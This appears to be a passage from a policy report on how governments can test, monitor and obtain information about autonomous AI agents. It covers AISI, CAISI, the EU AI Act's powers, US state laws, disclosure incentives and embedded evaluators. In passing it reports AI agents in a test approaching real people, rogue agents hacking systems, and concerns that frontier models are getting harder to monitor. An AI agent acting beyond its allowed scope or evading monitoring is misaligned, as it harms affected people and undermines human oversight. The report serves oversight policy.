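Testing costs much more. To check the claim of less than one serious outage per thousand days, an authority would need 3,000 days of testing. It could simulate them in parallel, but if each simulated day used £100 of computing, they would cost £300,000 for one model in one configuration. Reading the 3,000 logs at two hours each would then take one person about three and a half years, so the authority would have to let AI read most of them and check a sample by hand. It would also need engineers to build a realistic copy of the hospital's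 network, and others to watch the agent while it ran.

An investigation needs both technical and non-technical staff at short notice. After agents in AISI's July test approached real people, the institute worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and warn the affected users. Mondaq's legal analysis *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that other organisations may have no process for this. It also lists legal questions that such incidents raise, such as breach of a platform's terms and unauthorised access, so investigators need lawyers and properly kept logs.

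Britain plans to give some of this work to a separate body, the National Agentic Security Unit. The 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for the unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working on ways to contain such incidents. Separating investigators from testers seems wise, because the next incident might again begin in one of AISI's own tests.

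The need for secrecy raises the cost of building this capacity. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the plan for AISI under its original name, argued that only governments can run tests on matters of national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Testing whether an agent could shut down a power station, for example, requires knowing how someone might do it. The authority would also hold developers' secrets. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that AI agents doing research inside developers have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one of these agents could subtly influence future AI systems. Attackers would therefore have reason to steal an authority's records of how the agents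 work, and the authority would need vetted staff and secure computers to protect them.

### Three public bodies of unequal size

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the public bodies that might do this work. It reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. The £1.5 billion isn't comparable with a yearly budget, because the computing belongs to national programmes that other researchers also use. These figures may be slightly out of date, since AISI's website also names an interim director who no longer runs the institute.

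AISI's team of a hundred technical specialists is large for a government but small for the range of work it covers. AISI lists seven research areas, including cyber misuse, the autonomy of AI systems and their influence on people, so an even split would give each area about fourteen specialists. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

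The institute also has to spend time explaining its work to politicians. In September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

CAISI has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing.

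The EU AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, and it needs a different mix of staff to use them. When the European Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists. That figure can't be compared directly with AISI's count, which covers only technical staff. The office may have to defend its decisions in court. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to contribute expertise to voluntary good practice. If Britain gave AISI the power to refuse permission for an agent, the institute would need many more lawyers, and probably more testers too.

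### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI had leadership problems as well as money problems in 2026. In April, Collin Burns became its director and lost the job within days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials demanded his resignation after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If that is accurate, the government removed him for having the kind of experience the job seems to require. Loyalty is a legitimate concern when former employees judge the developer they worked for, but excluding them leaves few candidates.

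Chris Fall, who had a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month. In June, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, Fall was responsible for talks with the company's executives about restoring access to two of its models. He resigned in July, after three months. An official told reporters that the department had always regarded his appointment as interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute and had reportedly spent the previous weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, became acting director. In November he was still doing both jobs.

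By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. In early November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

Critics see a loss of independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who could serve the public. President Trump has also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An office concerned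 mainly with foreign adversaries could easily overlook a hospital patient's interest in a safe booking system.

More hopefully, CAISSI could gain standing. With $10 million and no permanent director, it has little influence to lose, and it may find it easier to get money and staff if the White House listens to its officials.

A safety institute can be reliable even if it is close to the head of government. AISI's chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and the institute advertises its direct lines to 10 Downing Street. But AISI publishes research, including an account of its own failed test, so outsiders can look for signs that someone has softened its findings. The Associated Press reported that critics feared changes to CAISSI's findings, but it did not report that anyone had made any. As long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside government can check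 for such changes, and the critics' fears are hard to dismiss.

### Pay, promotion and clearances

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has partly avoided the civil service's pay problem. Its summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, places the role outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs and adds a technical allowance to the base salary.

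| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between about two-fifths and half of total pay. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to employees' pensions, but nothing on the allowance. At the top level, that comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution covered the full £145,000.

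Developers pay senior safety staff much more than the state does. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary, more than £400,000, is nearly three times AISI's top salary and about one-eighteenth of CAISI's yearly funding. The job is more senior than most at AISI, so the comparison exaggerates the pay gap for an ordinary researcher, but the shares could make the true gap larger.

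Some people accept lower pay to work in government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has recruited top technical talent despite its salaries, and the institute can offer early access to models from several developers and freedom from commercial pressure. AISI could probably also afford to pay more. Pay and pensions for a hundred technical staff on the top salary would cost about £17 million, a quarter of its annual funding. Doubling their salaries would still leave about half of the budget for everything else. The difficulty is more political than financial, because a department might find it hard to explain why a thirty-year-old engineer earns more than the officials who run it.

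Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrate people. Recruiters who can't see candidates' names, or who must ask everyone the same questions, may fail to recognise someone with a rare skill. These practices exist for good reasons, and a safety institute that drops them risks more favouritism. Wallich prefers "Class Approvals", which AISI has piloted. They allow quicker hiring while keeping interviews and oversight.

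Hiring at AISI is still a long process. Applicants for the advertised post face a screening interview, a take-home test, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders. The successful candidate then needs security clearance, which normally requires having lived in the UK for the past five years. AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality, but a specialist who moved from California two years ago could have to wait three more years for clearance. Wallich says the rules can keep such experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. An institute could give them work that involves no secrets, but it might particularly need them to test an agent's hacking skill, which may involve secrets.

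### Whether officials can keep up

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), a set of proposals from the think tank Institute for Progress, puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at about seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. By that measure, if hiring and clearance together take six months, a cybersecurity specialist would start work facing systems more than twice as capable as those that existed when they applied.

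In a letter to the Prime Minister, which de Zoete and Burnikell signed on 29 November 2026, AISI's directors said that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times, though they described themselves as highly uncertain. Inc. Russia reports that they also worry about developers' capacity for oversight. They think that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, developers will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors also listed factors that might slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results.

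According to the letter, the agents that OpenAI's researchers used in September 2026 would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, not counting shares, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If AISI's hundred technical staff earned £110,000 on average, matching that ratio would cost £22 million a year, a third of AISI's funding. OpenAI, by contrast, pays only what its own models cost to run.

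Governments can still make good use of agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that British officials used frontier models to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, all of which have since been fixed. But the best models for this work come from the companies whose agents authorities have to judge. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That seems reasonable for studying diseases, but if AISI used an OpenAI model to read an OpenAI agent's logs, it would have to consider whether the model might overlook the same things as the agent. Using models from two or three companies would reduce that risk but not remove it.

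The state does not need as many experts as developers have. Wallich notes that public investment in AI safety grows more slowly than private AI research, and that will probably remain true. But an authority has a much smaller task than the developer if it only has to separate agents that need close supervision from those that can mostly work alone. It can leave most testing to the developer, focus on the weakest-looking evidence, and repeat a few tests without warning. A few hundred capable people could probably do this for products such as the coding agent, but it is less clear that they could do it for models that developers use only internally. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by developers of how much of their own research is automated, so officials may not know which systems to examine.

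### Paying for more capacity

Britain has started by giving AISI an extra £120 million in the Budget. The Treasury's announcement gives no period for this money, but spending it over three years on top of existing funding would raise AISI's budget by about 60%. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, calls the increase "a welcome win" because techUK had asked for it.

More funding will not attract many specialists unless pay rules change. Other countries could copy AISI's allowance. In the United States, Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the general federal scale because it competes with banks and law firms for staff, and Congress could do the same for CAISI. Fist and colleagues include the government's technical capacity among seven areas for action, but they want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could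 misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Raising pay at an existing centre carries less of that risk than creating a new agency.

Developers could also fund the work through a levy. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and the European Commission can charge the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for supervising them. A 0.1% levy on a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's current funding. If the authority charged for each application, its income would also rise with its workload, so it could hire more reviewers when more developers asked for longer unattended runs.

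An authority funded by a levy on a few companies may hesitate to do anything that reduces that income. The legislature could reduce this risk by fixing the levy formula in law, giving the companies no say over how the authority spends the money, and promising a minimum budget from taxes.

Governments can save money by pooling their efforts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have set up bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), often with British help. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as a blueprint for governments that lack the technical understanding to police AI. In 2026 AISI announced that it would work more closely with Germany and Australia, and released parts of its testing software for anyone to use. 10 Downing Street has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries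 and promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

Sharing makes most sense for the expensive parts of testing. Once one institute has built a convincing simulation of a hospital network, ten others can use it for little more than the cost of computing. But a weakness in a shared simulation would mislead every institute that used it, so it would help if at least one built its own. Some tests also depend on secrets that governments will not share, even with allies.

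Each country would still have to decide how much risk its own patients should bear. A small health regulator could do this with AISI's results and only a few staff who understand them. It could not rely on AISI for models the institute has been unable to test, and this autumn a White House request was enough to interrupt AISI's access.

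## Legal rights to developers' information

AISI's access could lapse because it depended on goodwill. A legal right to information would be harder to take away, but its value depends on what officials may ask for. If they ask whether a coding agent is safe enough to work alone for a day, the developer can say yes, and nobody can prove that it believed otherwise. The logs of every day-long run so far would be more useful, because the developer could conceal bad runs only by hiding or forging logs, which a court can punish and an unhappy employee can expose.

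Logs are also less likely than opinions to have been written to persuade, because engineers usually keep them for their own use before anyone thinks of showing them to an official. A developer can slant an opinion without penalty, so officials can rely on it only as far as the developer's interests match the public's.

### What officials can infer from silence

Even without a legal right to the information, officials can sometimes work out what a developer would prefer to hide. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that a seller who can prove how good a product is will usually do so, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who stays quiet.

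Suppose ten developers have each tested a coding agent for a thousand days. The best agent caused one serious outage, the next caused two, and so on up to ten. Each developer can publish its figure or keep quiet, but can't fake it. An official who hears nothing would guess the average, 5.5, for each. The developers with one to five outages would look better than that if they published, so they do. The official then knows that the silent ones had between six and ten, an average of eight, and now the developers with six and seven would rather publish too. The average among the rest rises to nine and then to 9.5, until only the developer with ten outages stays silent, and the official can infer its figure.

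Governments would hardly need disclosure laws if developers behaved like this, but the reasoning holds only if the official knows that the developer has the evidence. Suppose only half of developers have run the test, and those that haven't can't prove it. Developers with one to six outages still publish, but the official can't distinguish those with seven or more from developers that never ran the test, and the best guess for any silent developer is about 6.4 outages. A developer that expects a bad result may also decide not to run the test. Developers can be genuinely unaware, too. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A right to see test results is therefore much more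 useful alongside a duty to run the tests and keep the logs.

A developer can also mislead by running twenty tests and publishing only the best three, even if it reports those three honestly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that Congress ask AI companies under oath whether any of their safety tests had results too embarrassing to publish. An official with a right to a complete list of tests could see which results were unpublished and ask for them.

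A developer has no reason to disclose information unless withholding it does the developer some harm. In Grossman's account, a seller who withholds information loses a sale because buyers assume the worst, but AISI can't stop anyone from releasing a model, so its suspicions do a developer little harm. Officials also can't conclude anything from silence when a developer has an unrelated reason for it, such as a request from its own government.

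### AISI's lost access in September 2026

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and that similar American organisations did get access.

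AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had the model. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report, some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for this. Anthropic declined to comment. It had earlier said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

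A clearer case arose three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

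AISI replied that it "continues to work closely" with the US government and with both developers, and that no country can tackle these risks alone. It did not say when it would receive the models. De Zoete had made a stronger defence in his letter to the committee. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he wrote that AISI's trusted relationships let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, and he pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before release. That test was valuable, but it happened because OpenAI agreed to it, and AISI could not require the same for Mythos 5.1.

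The Americans had a serious reason for going first: according to Mint, the White House wanted time to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. If that was the whole reason, the missing test results are no evidence of whether the models were dangerous, because the White House would have made the same request for a harmless model. In that case, British officials could not treat the silence as an admission, the way buyers in Grossman's model would.

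A British disclosure law might not have helped much with Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make disclosure a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this one there. If the US government forbade a company to share a model, as it did for a few weeks in June when it put export controls on Mythos and Fable, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and would probably obey its own. A legal right to information would be more useful for ordinary products like the coding agent, which developers want to sell in Britain and which the US government has less reason to withhold from foreigners.

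### What the European Commission can demand

Until August 2026 the EU was in much the same position as Britain. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without agreeing on access, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to compel both companies to provide access.

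Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, or any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a demand. Officials may talk to the provider informally first, which could help them find out which records exist.

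Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it. The Commission can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The AI Office may evaluate a model only to check compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. In either case, it must consult a board of member states.

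*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that intentionally or negligently ignore a request, give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuse access. The maximum for a provider with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. The provider has a right to be heard before being fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

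The Commission used these powers almost at once. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in such dealings, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests came on 24 August and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

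These opening questions were sensible, but most required companies to describe their own practices, so the answers would be more like opinions than logged records. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

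On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Both companies had briefed it on incidents before these became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question matters most for autonomy decisions, because letting a model run longer on its own can't be justified by monitoring that no longer works.

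Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, but the Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The extent of these powers over a developer's own use of its models is less clear. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explains when a model counts as being on the market because its provider has built it into its own system. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. This suggests that the strongest models are covered even if nobody outside the company uses them. However, the explanation rests on a recital, a non-binding part of the Act's preamble that guides interpretation, and the Act also exempts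 some research. Newsit reports that the Commission might treat the summer's break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would test how wide the research exemption is.

### What the American states receive

State laws in the US rely less on officials asking for information. They list what a developer must publish or send without being asked.

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Developers must publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models.

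The law also gives the state some information that the public doesn't get. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53*, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is one of the few legal duties that apply to a developer during the months when a model runs inside the company before release. But a summary leaves out most of what an official would want to check, and SB 53 gives the office no general right to ask for the full assessment. The state's attorney general could demand more documents in an investigation, though that would usually come after something had gone wrong.

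Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law follows the California template and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the country, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is partly right, because the auditor will be able to look behind the developer's public statements, but will check only whether the company has complied with its own framework. If the framework has no rule about deployment credentials, a developer that hands them out freely can still pass the audit.

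New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging across the three states, which should reduce the need for developers to write a different report for each one.

| Law | Who gets the information | What they get | When | Internal use of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, further information and access to the model, including source code | On request, since 2 August 2026 | Probably covered for models with systemic risk, but the Act exempts some research |
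| California SB 53 | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Public frameworks and release reports; confidential risk summaries; incident reports | Before each new model; within 15 days of discovering an incident | Summaries, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and state regulators | Frameworks, release reports, incident reports and disclosure statements | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Follows the California template |
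| Illinois SB 315 | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours; audits from 2028 | Regular summaries |

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concerned the private bodies that would certify or audit AI systems. Neither bill would have given officials a general right to demand a developer's logs.

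Congress could obtain some of the same evidence through committee hearings, which do not require passing a law. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill would struggle to get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. He suggests using hearings to ask companies which models they are training now and what evidence they have that automating more of their own research is safe. Hearings are a good way to get answers on the record, but Congress could not hold one each time a developer changed a default setting.

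### Before the agent's first unattended day

Suppose the developer of the coding agent plans to let it work alone for a day with a hospital's deployment credentials. An official would want to see logs of earlier day-long runs, the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and records of what the agent did when something blocked it.

California would probably receive none of this beforehand. The developer may not owe the state a new report, because the model is the same and only the setting has changed. The harm from a day without a booking system would also fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Afterwards, the developer might still have nothing to report, because the law's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or bodily injury. The laws in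 New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, so they would probably leave the same gap. These definitions are reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but as a result the laws cover few of the autonomy decisions that developers make from week to week.

The European Commission could ask for all of it before the decision, if it knew the decision was coming. The developer might object that one hospital's outage is not a systemic risk, but this objection would be weaker if the company planned to switch on the same setting for thousands of customers at once. The Commission also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which seems to include the coding agent. For these systems, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Interviews could be especially useful,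 since an engineer may remember a worrying run that isn't in any report.

Developers can change their products faster than the Commission can review information about them. Anthropic switched on its new default for Claude Code a week after announcing it. The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August and, as ECO reports, was still analysing the answers on 9 November, eleven weeks later. The Commission has a legal right to request evidence before the decision, but developers don't have to wait for its analysis, so the evidence will often arrive after the agent has started work.

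AISI could not compel developers to provide information at either stage. A cooperative developer might still give it everything it wanted, perhaps sooner than the Commission would get it.

A short notice period would make the European right much more useful, because without some delay officials can use their rights mostly to find out why an accident happened. The law could require developers to tell the authority a month before they let agents work unattended with credentials for essential services such as hospitals. The wait would inconvenience developers and hospitals that want the agents sooner. It would be excessive for a shoe shop's website, so the law would have to define essential services carefully.

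A long delay does not help officials if nobody tells them which questions to ask. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on other developers' models. Tips through either channel could alert the office to a developer's unannounced plan, or to a bad test that the developer left out of its documents.

### Trade secrets and leaks

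Developers object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a full account of how a classifier works, and that risk could discourage companies from investing in better ones. This is a strong objection to publishing everything, but a much weaker one to showing the same information to an official who must keep it confidential.

California's law, *SB 53*, uses both methods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the law's public reports with the EU's system, where similar information goes directly to regulators. Developers may black out parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The California Legislature's text of *SB 53* exempts their incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. From 2027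 the state will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident information, but there are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess who was involved.

Readers can't tell whether redacted text describes a clever technique or a terrible test result, so a developer concealing bad results looks the same as one protecting trade secrets. SB 53 reduces this problem a little by requiring developers to explain the reason for a redaction as far as they can, and to keep the full text for five years. The problem would shrink much more if an official could read the full text and publicly confirm that the redactions were justified, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

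Leaks to attackers are a more serious worry than the disclosure of trade secrets. An authority that collects secrets from every leading developer would be a better target for spies than any single developer. In May, journalists asked the Commission how it would protect a frontier model if it got access to one, and The Decoder reports that a spokesperson offered no specifics.

Wiblin argues that developers are not very secure either. He thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies, which would give it more access to them than the US government has. Although unproven, this possibility is a reminder that keeping information from officials does not keep it safe.

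The risk also depends on what the authority takes away. Officials can judge the coding agent by testing it through an API, so the model, which is the most valuable thing to steal, can stay on the developer's computers. The developer may then see what they are testing and could train the model to do well on the same questions, so the law should forbid it to use records of the tests. Logs are less sensitive than the model, except for examples of successful attacks that others could copy. Officials could read those examples at the developer's offices and take away only their notes.

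### More than anyone can read

The last objection is that developers will hand over too much. The main work on this problem, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), is about American agencies that make rules, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. These agencies must consider the comments that companies and others send them, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important one. The process does not penalise a company for sending thousands of pages of technical detail, but a company that leaves a point out may be unable to raise it in court later, so it has a strong reason to include everything.

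Wagner calls the lack of this restraint *filter failure*. It favours whoever can afford to produce and read the material, usually the regulated industry. Groups that speak for the public drop out because they can't keep up, and officials spend their time answering the companies' points. Wagner calls the result *information capture*, in which a party gains control over a decision through the volume and cost of the information it supplies. This can happen even when all the information is true and the officials are honest.

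The Commission writes the questions in requests under the AI Act, which is an advantage over rule-making. But the penalties encourage the excess that Wagner describes. Article 101 provides penalties for incomplete answers but not for excessive ones, so a careful lawyer will advise the developer to send more. Sending more also protects the developer later. If a hospital's systems fail and the warning was on page 40,000, the developer can truthfully say that it told the authority.

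AI adds to the volume of material an authority has to read. A developer's agents could write a detailed commentary overnight on every log from a trial at fifty hospitals. The authority can use AI to help read it, but if both sides rely on AI, the people responsible for the decision may have read very little of the evidence.

One remedy is for officials to choose a random sample of logs to read. If 1% of the logs contain an attempt at something destructive, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At two hours per log, reading the sample would take one person about fifteen weeks, or five people three weeks. Random selection also prevents the developer from showing only its best runs. Sampling works badly for rare events, however. If only one log in a thousand contains such an attempt, officials would need to read about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding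 one.

For rare events, it would be better to make the developer select the runs. An authority could ask for the ten that most worried the company's staff, with a page on each and the names of anyone who disagreed about how serious it was. The developer could not easily overwhelm officials with documents in response. If it left out a run its engineers had been discussing for weeks, the answer would be misleading and the company could be fined. The request would still miss anything nobody at the company had noticed, so officials would need the random sample as well.

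## Private evaluators as a substitute for public expertise

Reading that random sample takes people who know what an ordinary run looks like, and few authorities employ them. In autumn 2026 developers began to offer private organisations as a substitute. These organisations, several of them non-profits, would send staff to work inside the company and publish what they found. Such organisations are called *embedded evaluators*.

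Relying on private evaluators suits a government with little money, because the evaluators already have the skills and cost the taxpayer nothing. But the authority then learns only what the developer has agreed to let the evaluators see and publish, so the terms of that agreement matter a great deal.

### How evaluators got inside

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow progress. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", meaning access comparable to that of the developer's own risk staff.

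Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month, but it commits them to less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, a company could meet that pledge with an auditor who sees only summaries.

Outsiders had tested models for years, but they usually tested the finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the developer is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the first signs of trouble appeared during training.

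The evaluators also worked under restrictive terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through an API under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The same was true when METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

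### Six people at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic was encouraging staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

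Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it. METR's team is also kept separate from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves the six with fewer colleagues who can check their work.

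METR doesn't need approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

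METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level would see less but have similar rights to publish. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Accenture, another of the evaluators, is an awkward choice because a harsh report on Claude could hurt its sales. The consulting company helps other businesses adopt Claude under a partnership that it and Anthropic announced in December 2025. Its AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing, with more limited access than METR.

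### Four assessors at OpenAI

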